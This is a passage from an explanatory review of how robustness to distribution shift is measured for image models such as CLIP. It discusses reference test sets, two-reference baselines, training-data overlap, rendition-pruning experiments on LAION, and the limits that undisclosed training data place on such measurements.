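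Loza and colleagues also conclude that pre-training on real tables gives no extra robustness. The average drop was 0.019 for models they class as trained on real data and 0.012 for those trained on artificial data. The grouping is unreliable, because the paper lists Google's TabFM among the models trained on real data but elsewhere describes its training data as synthetic. The two averages also don't cover the same tests, because TabFM and LimiX, a model from the artificial-data group, have no results for Voting, where the drops were smallest.

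## How the choice of reference test set changes the ranking

Most studies that found web-trained models unusually robust measured ID accuracy on ImageNet, even when the models had never trained on it. Shi and colleagues repeated such comparisons with a second reference test set, made from the kind of images the web-trained models had trained on. On several shifts, this reversed the ranking of web-trained and ImageNet-trained models.

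### The same models in a different order

The first comparison includes 36 models trained on ImageNet and 13 CLIP models trained on all or part of the 15-million-image YFCC subset. The ImageNet group contains ordinary classifiers and some CLIP models trained on captions made of "A photo of a" and the class name. ImageNet-V2 is the shifted test set, and each group has its own fitted line.

When the horizontal axis shows ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC line is higher over nearly the whole range, as *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* had found. When it shows accuracy on a test set of YFCC images instead, the ImageNet line is mostly higher. Every model has the same ImageNet-V2 accuracy in both plots, so the change in which group looks more robust comes only from the models' horizontal positions.

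The ranking also reversed with CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. To test ImageNet classifiers on CIFAR-10's ten classes, the team mapped some of the 1,000 ImageNet classes to those ten, so that a particular breed of dog, for example, counts as "dog". Among models with equal CIFAR-10 accuracy, those trained on ImageNet did better on CIFAR-10.2, as Miller and colleagues had also found, but they did worse among models with equal accuracy on the mapped ImageNet classes.

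Changing the reference test set does not always reverse the ranking. On ImageNet-R, the YFCC models lead when ImageNet is the reference, but the two groups are about equal when YFCC is the reference.

### Why an unfamiliar reference makes a model look robust

Suppose model E trained on dataset 1 and model F on dataset 2, and each does better on test images from its own dataset. They are equally accurate on the shifted data.

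| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test set 1 | 75% | 70% |
| Accuracy on test set 2 | 70% | 75% |
| OOD accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| ρ with test set 1 as reference, line through E | 0 | +6.2 points |
| ρ with test set 2 as reference, line through F | +6.2 points | 0 |
| ρ with both as references, equal weights | 0 | 0 |

Both lines have a slope of 1 on the logit scale. E's odds of a right answer are 3 to 1 on test set 1 and 1.5 to 1 on the shifted data, so on the line through E, every model's odds halve under the shift. F's odds on test set 1 are 7 to 3. Halving them gives a predicted OOD accuracy of 53.8%, and F's actual accuracy of 60% is 6.2 points higher. With test set 2 as the reference, the two models swap places, and E is 6.2 points above the line through F.

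E and F have equal OOD accuracy, so F's positive score comes from its lower accuracy on test set 1. Choosing other baseline models would not change their ranking. Equal OOD accuracy makes their w* zero, so any rising baseline ranks the model that is less accurate on the reference test set first. A line midway between them would give E about −3 points and F about +3, still a gap of about 6 points.

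Giving each model its own reference test set, so that E and F both have 75% ID accuracy, does not solve the problem, because the same accuracy can be harder to reach on one test set than on another. If test set 2 had harder images or more wrong labels, models trained on dataset 2 would have lower ID accuracy and would look more robust for that reason alone.

#### How large the home advantage is

Shirali and Hardt (2023) provide separate evidence in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* that models do better on test images from their own source. They tried to recreate ImageNet by searching the captions of LAION-400M. They kept an image if its caption contained the exact name of an ImageNet class and was close in meaning to the class's name and dictionary definition. The resulting dataset, LAIONet, has 822,000 images in 915 classes.

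Models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on LAIONet than on ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP's accuracy differed by only about 2% between the two sets, so LAIONet's images are probably not much harder in general. Shirali and Hardt acknowledge that CLIP may have had some advantage because they used its text encoder to select the images, but they got consistent results with a different text encoder.

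"What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION" traces the difference to how people chose ImageNet's images. ImageNet's annotators looked at each picture before accepting it, and probably preferred typical views of the object. LAIONet's images were selected by caption alone, which lets in more unusual views. For almost two thirds of the classes, images of the same class were significantly less alike in LAIONet than in ImageNet, and ImageNet models did worst on the classes with the most varied images. The three versions of ImageNet-V2 also fit this explanation, because the versions whose images had been accepted by fewer crowd workers were more like LAIONet.

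Models trained on ImageNet may owe some of their advantage on its test set to near duplicates in the training data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found near duplicates of 2.67% of ImageNet's test images in its training set, but of only 0.14% in LAION-400M. Even if a model classified all of those images correctly only because of the duplicates, its ImageNet accuracy would rise by less than three points, so duplicates can explain only part of the advantage.

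### A baseline with two reference test sets

Shi and colleagues propose using a reference test set for each training dataset. With two datasets, the baseline becomes

logit(y) = w₁·logit(x₁) + w₂·logit(x₂) + b,

where x₁ and x₂ are a model's accuracies on the two reference test sets and y is the predicted OOD accuracy. Least squares chooses w₁, w₂ and b, as it chose w and b before. Plotted in three dimensions on the logit scale, the baseline is a plane, and the paper calls the pattern "accuracy on the plane". Multi-ID effective robustness is the model's actual OOD accuracy minus the plane's prediction, in percentage points:

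ρ(f) = acc_ood(f) − β(acc₁(f), acc₂(f)).

If w₂ is zero, this is the ordinary score with test set 1 as the reference.

Models E and F show how the second reference helps. On the logit scale, E leads by 0.251 on test set 1 and trails by the same amount on test set 2, so F's residual is higher than E's by 0.251·(w₁ − w₂). This difference is zero when the weights are equal and about 0.1 when they are 0.7 and 0.3, or 2.4 percentage points near 60% accuracy. How well the method reduces the home advantage therefore depends on whether the weights are right, and the weights still depend on the models in the fit.

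In principle, the formula extends to any number of training datasets, with one more term for each. Researchers would then need more models to estimate all the weights. Shi and colleagues compare only two datasets at a time.

The method also assumes that the reference test sets are closer to each other than to the shifted one. This assumption is reasonable for ImageNet-Sketch, since ImageNet, YFCC and LAION all consist largely of ordinary photographs. It is more doubtful for ImageNet-V2, which was built using ImageNet's own procedure. ImageNet models lose 11 to 14 points on ImageNet-V2 and 5 to 12 on LAIONet, so the size of the drop does not clearly show whether a test set is shifted or is a second reference. A test set of LAION images could reasonably be treated as another shift for ImageNet models, but the two-reference score counts their weakness there as lower ID accuracy.

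### Labels from captions

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 have labelled test sets, but YFCC and LAION have only the text that came with each image. Shi and colleagues made test sets from them in three steps:

1. They searched the text for ImageNet class names, using the tags in YFCC and the whole caption in LAION.
2. They kept an image only if its text matched exactly one class.
3. For every class with at least 100 such images, they set aside 50 for testing and kept them out of training.

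This gave 22,550 YFCC images in 451 classes and 20,400 LAION images in 408 classes. Each comparison uses only the classes that appear in all of its test sets, so it covers fewer than half of ImageNet's classes.

Labels made this way contain mistakes, since a word in a caption may have another meaning or name something outside the picture. Shirali and Hardt compared captions with dictionary definitions to reduce mistakes of the first kind. If wrong labels lower every model's accuracy by about the same amount, the intercept b can absorb most of the effect. Wrong labels do more harm if models trained on captions reproduce them. For example, a model that has often seen "jaguar" in captions of cars might answer "jaguar" for a car, and a test set with the same mistake would count that as correct. The model's YFCC or LAION accuracy would then be too high, and its effective robustness too low. Shi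 and colleagues accept that human labelling could give better test sets, but consider the automatic ones good enough for reasonable results.

### Why the fit includes models trained on mixed data

Models trained on a single dataset provide little information about the two weights. Training a model on more ImageNet images raises its accuracy on both reference test sets together, so many combinations of w₁ and w₂ fit equally well. Adding models trained only on YFCC helps, but the tilt of the fitted plane then depends on the gap between two narrow bands of points, one for each training dataset.

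Shi and colleagues therefore also trained models on random mixtures of ImageNet and YFCC, or of ImageNet and LAION, ranging from 1% of one dataset and 99% of the other to half of each. These models have combinations of accuracies that the other models lack. They make up 54 of the 103 models in the YFCC comparison and 56 of the 107 in the LAION comparison. To vary overall accuracy, Shi and colleagues trained other models on 5% to 50% of a single dataset.

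When fitted without the mixed models, the plane still predicted their OOD accuracies with an average error of 0.5 to 0.7 points on ImageNet-V2. The errors were larger on the other shifts, reaching 2.9 points on ObjectNet in the LAION comparison. Including the mixed models in the fit cut that error to 1.5 points but made little difference in most of the other cases. The predictions made without the mixed models are better evidence for a plane than a high R², because those models had no influence on the fit. They also agree with the in-between lines for mixed web data in *Quality Not Quantity*.

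### How much of the difference remains

The table shows the mean absolute error, in percentage points, of predicting OOD accuracy from one reference test set (ImageNet) and from two.

| Training datasets compared | Shifted test set | Error, one reference | Error, two references | R², one reference | R², two references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet-V2 | 1.44 | 0.54 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
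| | ImageNet-R | 2.55 | 1.30 | 0.879 | 0.965 |
| | ImageNet-Sketch | 1.56 | 1.31 | 0.928 | 0.945 |
| | ObjectNet | 2.60 | 1.98 | 0.903 | 0.936 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet-V2 | 1.33 | 0.51 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| | ImageNet-R | 9.23 | 1.32 | 0.216 | 0.982 |
| | ImageNet-Sketch | 7.90 | 2.10 | 0.281 | 0.937 |
| | ObjectNet | 2.88 | 2.38 | 0.849 | 0.906 |

Adding a predictor to a least-squares fit can never lower R² on the fitted models, so an increase alone is not evidence that the predictor is useful. But with more than 100 models, one extra weight would raise R² only slightly by chance, far less than the rise from 0.216 to 0.982. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, LAION models are so much better than ImageNet models of equal ImageNet accuracy that one line cannot describe both groups. The fit improves much less on ObjectNet, where the average error is about two points even with two references.

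The next table gives average effective robustness over the shifted test sets in each comparison. The CIFAR-10 comparison uses CIFAR-10 as its only reference and CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2 and CINIC-10 as its shifted test sets. CINIC-10 is another collection of small images in the same ten classes.

| Comparison | Models | ρ, one reference | ρ, two references |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | −1.57 | +0.07 |
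| | YFCC | +2.59 | +0.77 |
| | Mixed | +0.73 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| | LAION | +5.96 | 0.00 |
| | Mixed | +3.32 | +0.16 |
| CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | −1.43 | −0.76 |
| | ImageNet | +2.58 | +0.04 |
| | Mixed | −0.24 | +0.28 |

The ImageNet models have negative scores in the first two comparisons because the baseline is fitted to all three groups together, so the gap between groups is more informative than either group's score. LAION models led ImageNet models by 11.0 points with one reference test set, but the two groups were level when two reference sets were used. The YFCC models' lead shrank from 4.2 points to 0.7, and the ImageNet models' lead over CIFAR-10 models shrank from 4.0 to 0.8.

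Individual models vary widely around these averages. On ImageNet-R, LAION models had a mean ρ of +9.48 and a standard deviation of 8.84 with one reference. With two references, the mean was −0.65 and the standard deviation 1.05. The second test set therefore explains much of the variation among LAION models as well as the gap between them and the ImageNet models. On ObjectNet, it explains little of the variation among ImageNet models, whose standard deviation in the LAION comparison fell only from 4.48 to 4.18 points.

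Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no more effective robustness than standard classifiers, and that their scores are high mainly because ImageNet does not match their training data. Fang and colleagues also attributed the high scores to the training data, but took them as a sign that training on varied images makes a model more robust. The near-zero averages alone do not show which explanation is right, because adding a second reference test set could also remove a real advantage from the score if accuracy on that set indicates which data a model was trained on.

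The two-reference score measures only whether a model does better on sketches than its accuracy on both reference test sets would suggest. It doesn't change how many shifted images the model gets right. Someone who knows two models' ImageNet accuracies and wants to predict which will do better on sketches can still use ImageNet alone as the reference.

### Models outside the fit

Shi and colleagues then scored models they had not used to fit the baseline. These included published models from OpenCLIP, a project that trains CLIP models on public data, and models the team had fine-tuned on ImageNet. The team applied WiSE-FT to some of the fine-tuned models, with equal weight on the networks before and after fine-tuning. The table gives the scores for models pre-trained on LAION.

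| | OpenCLIP, zero-shot | WiSE-FT | Plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ρ, one reference | +22.59 | +8.29 | −1.29 |
| Average ρ, two references | +1.30 | +4.68 | +2.01 |
| ImageNet-V2, two references | +0.38 | +0.81 | +0.51 |
| ImageNet-R, two references | +7.49 | +7.40 | +2.27 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, two references | −1.31 | +10.21 | +7.50 |
| ObjectNet, two references | −1.35 | +0.31 | −2.26 |

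OpenCLIP falls from first place to last. Its original score was not trustworthy, because nearly all of it came from ImageNet-R (+39.80) and ImageNet-Sketch (+38.92), where the single-reference line fitted very badly. The new averages are also so close that the ranking depends on which shifts they include. Without ImageNet-Sketch, OpenCLIP would average about +2.2 and the plainly fine-tuned models about +0.2.

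The comparison does not show what fine-tuning does to an OpenCLIP model, because the team fine-tuned its own CLIP models instead. Those were trained on a random sample of 15 million LAION images, while the OpenCLIP models are vision transformers trained on LAION-400M. The OpenCLIP models had roughly 27 times as much training data as the largest LAION models in the fit, so their predicted OOD accuracy may be an extrapolation.

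OpenCLIP's remaining 7.49 points on ImageNet-R are too many to be sampling error. They may reflect real robustness or error from extrapolating the plane. They may also arise because LAION-400M is more similar to ImageNet-R than ImageNet's training images are, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues found.

The fine-tuned models rose in the ranking partly because the plane also takes accuracy on LAION images into account. Fine-tuning on ImageNet probably improves ImageNet accuracy more than LAION accuracy. If so, the plane predicts lower OOD accuracy for these models than for a LAION model with the same ImageNet accuracy, which raises their scores. Whether that is fair depends on what counts as their training data, since they learned from LAION first and then from ImageNet.

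Among models pre-trained on YFCC, SLIP ranked first with either baseline, though its average effective robustness fell from +10.56 to +3.19 when the baseline used two reference test sets. SLIP combines CLIP's training with SimCLR, which compares altered copies of one image. A zero-shot CLIP model from the same source as SLIP dropped from third of five (+5.35) to last (−1.34), while OpenCLIP's YFCC models went from +5.98 to +1.26. The OpenCLIP models and the zero-shot model are all CLIP models trained on YFCC, yet their two-reference scores differ by 2.6 points. A gap of two or three points between training methods is therefore weak evidence that one of them is more robust.

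Across both pre-training datasets, the two-reference baseline predicted OOD accuracy more closely in 27 of the 32 combinations of model type and shifted test set, less closely in four and equally well in one. Three of those four were on ImageNet-Sketch, where the average error for the LAION models with plain fine-tuning rose from 4.8 to 7.5 points.

The paper draws no firm conclusion about SLIP or WiSE-FT, which had the highest two-reference averages for YFCC and LAION pre-training. SLIP's altered images may change the training distribution enough that the YFCC test set no longer represents it. WiSE-FT's training distribution is unclear because its final weights are an average of two networks. The method requires researchers to know each model's training data, which is also a problem when that data is undisclosed.

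### Models trained on the same data

When all the models being compared were trained on one dataset, its test set is the natural reference, and a second reference is unnecessary in principle. Shi and colleagues checked whether adding one still changes the ranking. They compared the single-reference and two-reference scores using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of model pairs that the two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In each row of the table, the single-reference score uses the test set of the models' own training dataset.

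| Models ranked | Second reference | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | YFCC | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| YFCC | ImageNet | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| ImageNet | LAION | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| LAION | ImageNet | −0.49 | 0.65 | −0.27 | 0.65 |

The correlations range from 0.97 among the 37 ImageNet models to −0.49 among the 14 LAION models. The scores order 9 of 666 model pairs differently in the ImageNet group and 68 of 91 in the LAION group. On the CIFAR-like test sets, the correlations range from 0.67 to 0.96 for CIFAR-10 models and from 0.15 to 0.49 for ImageNet models.

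The negative value on ImageNet-V2 may partly reflect noise, because the two-reference scores of the LAION models have a standard deviation of only 0.57 points there. ImageNet-V2 has ten images per class, so a comparison limited to 408 classes uses at most 4,080 images, and the standard error of an accuracy around 50% is about 0.8 points. Models tested on the same images share some of that error, but much of the ranking could still be noise. On ObjectNet, the scores of ImageNet models vary by more than four points. Differences that large are more likely to remain when the baseline changes, and the rankings there mostly agree.

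Because the two scores can rank models differently, Shi and colleagues do not recommend replacing the original score when all the models share a training set. They intend their score mainly for models trained on different data and suggest using both scores. If both put two models in the same order, the choice between these two references does not matter for that pair. If they disagree, anyone who claims that one model is more robust must state which reference the claim depends on.

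### Studies that kept ImageNet as the reference

Some later work cites the problem but still uses a single reference. *Interpreting CLIP* states that when YFCC is added as a second reference, none of the models in Shi and colleagues' study is significantly more robust than the others. This slightly overstates the results for models outside the fit, some of which kept several points on individual shifts. The paper uses ImageNet alone because it aims to find what distinguishes zero-shot CLIP models from ImageNet classifiers, and the two groups clearly differ only with that reference.

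The paper's main conclusion is that outlier features indicate robustness to the ImageNet shifts. Outlier features are components of a network's internal representation with values far above the average. The paper detects them with kurtosis, a statistic that is about 3 for normally distributed values and much higher when a few values are extreme. Many of the zero-shot models trained on web collections had high kurtosis, while ImageNet classifiers and CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions had values near 3.

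With two reference test sets, the same pattern could simply indicate that a model learned from web images. The paper also reports that kurtosis closely follows effective robustness as a network's weights move from the zero-shot version to the fine-tuned one. But this also moves the network gradually from web data toward ImageNet, so the result cannot separate the two explanations. The paper gets similar results from the ratio of shifted accuracy to ImageNet accuracy, but these don't help either because the ratio uses the same reference test set.

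*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* likewise computes β from ImageNet accuracy alone and compares CLIP with the models that Taori and colleagues collected. The effective robustness it reports for CLIP on natural shifts could be smaller if the baseline also included accuracy on images like CLIP's training data.

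## Whether shifted test sets are still new to models trained on web data

ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R count as shifted test sets because ImageNet has very few sketches, paintings or toys among its photographs. The web has plenty of them. A model trained on captioned web images may do well on sketches because it has learned from sketches. Its high effective robustness would then reflect what its training data covered, and would be only weak evidence of how it would handle a kind of image it had never seen.

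*Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey of how developers combine sources of training text, distinguishes tests that match the training data, tests that have no overlap with it, and tests that cover only part of it, which it calls "subset coverage". A test set of sketches has almost no overlap with the training data of an ImageNet model, but it is a case of subset coverage for a model trained on LAION. Shi and colleagues say it is unclear whether the usual shifted test sets are still out-of-distribution for models trained on web-scale data, and they list this among the limitations of their work.

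Two studies with the same lead author tested this by retraining CLIP on altered versions of LAION, and they seem to give opposite answers.

### Removing images close to the test sets

In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues asked whether CLIP does well on shifted test sets because LAION contains images very similar to the test images. They measured the similarity of two images by comparing their vectors from a CLIP image encoder. CLIP's accuracy on sketches rose with the similarity of the closest training image, from about 35% at a similarity of 0.38 to as much as 69% for sketches with a duplicate in the training data.

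This correlation doesn't prove that the close matches caused the right answers. Familiar objects drawn in a standard way could have many close matches and also be easy to recognise. The team therefore removed the close matches and trained CLIP again:

1. They started with LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without near duplicates, and added ImageNet's training images with simple captions.
2. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and recorded its similarity.
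3. They deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that.
4. They trained CLIP from scratch on the remaining images.

After step 3, no test sketch has a closer match in the training set than it would have in the training set of an ordinary ImageNet classifier. The table gives the resulting accuracies.

| Images removed from the training data | Number removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
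|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

The other four test sets were ImageNet's own, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Each had fewer than 400,000 close matches, and removing them changed accuracy on that test set by less than half a percentage point.

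Trained without the images close to ImageNet-Sketch, CLIP was still far above the baseline. A line fitted to ImageNet models predicts about 14% accuracy on the sketches for a model with 68.3% ImageNet accuracy. CLIP's ρ was about +31 points, compared with roughly +36 before the removal. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's performance, and they suggested that the scale and diversity of its data help it learn features that generalise better.

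However, the procedure equalises only the distance to the closest training image, and the pruned data still had many more images than ImageNet just beyond that distance. For ImageNet-Sketch, about 8.9 million images in the pruned data had more than 90% of the similarity required for removal, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet. The researchers also pointed out that pruning for a test sketch of a dog left sketches of other animals in the training data. They did not claim to have measured CLIP's true OOD performance, because that would require removing every sketch, and they had no reliable way to find them all.

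### Removing renditions altogether

A year later, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, built classifiers to find them. The team labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by texture. Images with fine surface detail counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. The team trained the classifiers on 13,000 of these images and used the rest to tune and test them.

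They then applied the classifiers to all of LAION-200M, with strict thresholds. On the images used for tuning, 98% of those selected for each category at these thresholds belonged to it. This gave two training sets, LAION-Natural with 57 million images and LAION-Rendition with 16 million. At these strict thresholds, renditions made up at least 7.9% of LAION-200M but only 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. With ordinary thresholds, the estimates were 13.9% and 1.2%.

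The shifted test sets needed cleaning as well. In a sample of 1,000 images from ImageNet-R, the team found 22 natural images and 119 ambiguous ones. They removed such images from ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and DomainNet, which covers about 345 kinds of object in photographs, paintings, clip art and other styles.

The table compares CLIP models trained on 57 million images each. The accuracies are averages over five cleaned test sets of natural images, including ImageNet's own, and seven cleaned test sets of renditions.

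| Training data | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural, with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as CLIP trained with them, and slightly more accurate on natural images. The gap was about the same with smaller training sets, down to 4 million images.

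Effective robustness followed the same pattern. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, the models trained on LAION-Natural had the lowest ρ of all the CLIP models and came much closer to ordinary ImageNet classifiers than the models trained on renditions did. But on the average of ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, every LAION subset gave about the same ρ. Renditions in the training data therefore explain much of CLIP's advantage on renditions but none of its advantage on photographs. LAION may cover the unusual photographs in ObjectNet and ImageNet-A better than ImageNet does, but this experiment didn't test that, because it didn't remove any particular kind of photograph.

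Comparing LAION-Natural with the random sample does not isolate the effect of renditions, because the random sample also includes ambiguous images that LAION-Natural excludes. The strict thresholds leave nearly 64% of LAION-200M in neither category, including some images that mix styles, such as a tattoo on a visible arm or a sculpture among real objects. The comparison with the mixed training set isolates the effect better, because the only change was to replace natural images with renditions. Renditions made up 23% of the mixed set, against an estimated 8% to 14% of the random sample, but the model trained on the mixed set was only about a point more accurate on renditions. The ambiguous images may therefore also have helped the model trained on the random sample.

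The researchers did not control which objects appeared in each training set, so LAION-Natural could also have had fewer examples of some classes. That is unlikely to be the main explanation, since its models did so well on natural images. In a separate set of hand-labelled images, about 5% of those the filter classed as natural were not, but any renditions it left in LAION-Natural would have biased the result the other way, by raising the models' accuracy on renditions.

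### Why the two results are compatible

The 2024 paper presents its result as a direct challenge to the 2023 one, but the two experiments removed different images, so the conflict is in the interpretation. The team ran the new classifiers on the 2023 training set with close matches to all six test sets removed, and found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images, more than 11 million, were renditions. By the same strict standard, LAION-200M originally had about 16 million renditions, so the 2023 procedure left roughly three quarters of them in place.

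The 2023 measurements still show that CLIP doesn't need to train on close copies of the test sketches to recognise them. But the later experiment shows that it does need training images in a similar style, which undermines the suggestion that large, varied data had taught it to handle new styles in general. CLIP may instead combine what it learned from different kinds of images, recognising a sketch of a dog because it trained on sketches of cats and photographs of dogs. The 2023 paper raised this possibility but did not test it.

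*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested CLIP using training sets with chosen combinations of styles and classes. CLIP did significantly better on an unseen style after training on several other styles than after training on natural images alone. Generalizing to unseen combinations of styles and classes was harder than expected. CLIP could do worse on unseen classes in a style after training on other classes in that style than after training on none of that style.

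Training on natural images also improved the 2024 models' accuracy on renditions, so models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. But adding a few renditions to the training set helped more than adding a much larger number of natural images.

### Whether a web reference test set adjusts for too much

These results raise a problem for the two-reference baseline of Shi and colleagues, which removed the LAION models' lead over ImageNet models. Their second reference test set came from LAION, and they describe no step that excluded renditions. If it resembles LAION as a whole, about 1,600 to 2,800 of its 20,400 images are renditions. A model that has learned from renditions will do better on those images, so the baseline will predict a higher accuracy on sketches and lower the model's effective robustness. The adjustment would then remove part of the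 effect researchers are trying to measure. This argument is an inference from the combined results of Shi and colleagues and Mayilvahanan and colleagues, and neither group makes it.

We can estimate how much the renditions matter from the 57-million-image models. Suppose a reference test set is 90% natural images and 10% renditions, and the models do as well on each part as in the table above. The model trained on LAION-Natural would score 37.5%, and the one trained on the mixture 39.2%. On the logit scale, they would differ by 0.07 on the reference and by 1.16 on renditions. With a weight of 1 on this reference, the baseline would explain only about 6% of their gap on renditions. If half of the reference images were renditions, it would explain about 43%. At their likely share, the renditions in the LAION test set can't by themselves explain why the LAION models' lead disappeared.

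A larger part of the explanation may be that the two reference accuracies together indicate which dataset a model was trained on, since models do best on images from the same source as their training data. A least-squares fit can therefore give LAION accuracy a high weight and ImageNet accuracy a low one. The baseline then predicts high accuracy on sketches for every model trained on LAION, whatever made those models good at sketches. Removing the renditions from the reference test set would not prevent this.

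Scoring a model trained on LAION-Natural against the two-reference baseline would be a good test, but neither paper reports such a score. The model should do about as well as an ordinary LAION model on both reference test sets, so the baseline would predict about the same accuracy on renditions. Its actual accuracy would probably be about 20 points below that prediction, giving a ρ of around −20. If so, the near-zero scores of ordinary LAION models mean that they recognise renditions about as well as expected of models whose training data contain the usual share of them.

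Training data affects a model's accuracy on LAION images, so adjusting for that accuracy can hide part of the training data's effect on robustness. The single-reference score has the same flaw, because training data also affects ImageNet accuracy. The flaw is worse with the LAION reference because accuracy on LAION images depends more directly on whether a model was trained on LAION.

### Comparing methods and comparing data

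The best reply to this objection is that Shi and colleagues used the adjusted score to answer a different question, whether new pre-training techniques make models more robust. Suppose a developer trains CLIP and an ordinary classifier on the same web images, and the two are equally accurate on those images and on sketches. CLIP's method has added nothing, even if both models are 20 points above a baseline fitted to ImageNet classifiers. Crediting CLIP with those 20 points would mislead anyone choosing between the two methods.

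For that purpose, the reference test set should contain renditions in the same proportion as the training data. This is also an inference, since Shi and colleagues don't discuss renditions in their reference test sets, but it follows from their aim of matching each reference test set to a training distribution.

The reply works for comparisons of training methods. Someone choosing between datasets needs a score that includes the effect of the renditions, since replacing 13 million natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a point. Users can't learn from either score how a LAION model will handle an unfamiliar kind of image, because the model has already seen sketches in training. Researchers can find that out by removing a style from the training data, as the 2024 study did, or by testing on images unlike anything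 on the web.

### Distortions designed to be new

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, tried to make images that would be new to models trained on web data. They first searched LAION for the kinds of corruption used in ImageNet-C and found examples easily. They then devised six distortions that were more artificial, including one that rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures and another that breaks it into bent vertical lines. They applied each distortion at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet test photographs, sorted into 16 broad classes such as "dog" and "boat".

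Part of their evidence that the distortions are new is a standard measure of the distance between two image collections, which compares their features in a CLIP network. The distance from LAION was about 70 for the new images and about 40 for ImageNet-C. Models also did worse on the new images, but this is weaker evidence, since an image can be hard without being unfamiliar. Any model would fail on an image if the blur were strong enough. The distortions did leave enough information for the task, since fine-tuning one model on distorted images raised its accuracy from 51.2% to 93.6% on the vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on images partly covered by stickers.

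The best models among the 58 tested matched or beat the best of 19 human participants in most conditions, although people did better on the strongest version of the vertical lines. This is good evidence that some web-trained models can handle images they are unlikely to have seen in training. But the study fitted no baseline to predict accuracy on the distorted images from accuracy on ordinary ones, so it doesn't show that these models have high effective robustness. The distortions are also synthetic, and robustness to synthetic changes has been a poor predictor of performance on new photographs.

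### When the training data are undisclosed

Mayilvahanan and colleagues could remove renditions from LAION because LAION is public. The companies behind most leading commercial models don't publish their training data, and OpenAI did not release the image-text pairs it used to train the original CLIP.

Outsiders therefore can't show that any reference test set is in-distribution for these models, whether the baseline uses one reference or two. A sample of public web images is a guess at the training data, and it may miss licensed, synthetic or private data. Outsiders also can't show that the shifted test set is new to the model.

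The resulting errors in ρ can go in either direction. If the training data contain images from the shifted test set, or many in the same style, ρ will be too high as a measure of robustness to new data. If they contain the reference images, ID accuracy will be inflated and ρ will be too low. Suppose a model has 75% OOD accuracy, and training on some of the reference images has raised its ID accuracy from 78% to 80%. With the baseline from the earlier worked example (w = 1, b = −0.5), its ρ is +4.2 points when it should be +6.7. Both errors can occur in one model, and an outsider can't tell which is larger.

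Unusual test images avoid part of this problem. Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two commercial models of the time, and found the distortions significantly challenging for them. The argument that these images are new to such models rests on how strange the distortions are, so it doesn't require access to the training data. But the distances were measured from LAION, and a company could have trained on heavily distorted images of its own. Now that the distortions are public, later models may also have learned from them.

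*OODBench* (2026) is a benchmark for models that take both images and text. Its test images come from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, and show objects in unusual forms or away from the main subject. It estimates with 95% confidence that, for at least 90% of open models, no more than 5% of such COCO images overlap in content with the training data. Partly on this basis, it argues that the test images are also out of distribution for closed models. That inference is plausible only if closed models have similar training data, which outsiders can't check. Even if they do, a result that holds for at least 90% of models may not hold for a particular one.

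Photographs taken after a company collected its training data can't be exact copies of training images. Their style may still be familiar to the model, and in the experiments on LAION, familiar styles mattered much more than close copies. For example, a web-trained model has already learned from millions of sketches, so the style of a newly drawn sketch isn't new to it.

Researchers who want to study a training method can train their own models on public data, but this takes a lot of computing even at a modest scale. The 2024 study used about 8,000 hours on A100 graphics processors to train about 28 small CLIP models, and its largest training set was about a seventh the size of LAION-400M. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their result to hold for larger datasets because the gap stayed stable from 4 million to 57 million images. Extending the result to commercial models trained on far more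 data is still an extrapolation, and only the developers of those models could test it directly.

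## Reference models built into the test set or the score

A fitted baseline usually draws on dozens of models, so one unusual model rarely changes it much. Some robustness measurements depend much more on a single outside model. Researchers may keep only the test images that this model gets wrong, or divide every other model's errors by its own. Either choice can change which models look robust.

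### Test images that one network got wrong

ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, taken from Flickr, iNaturalist and other sites. That network therefore scores zero on the set. The selection also lowers the score of any model that makes similar mistakes.

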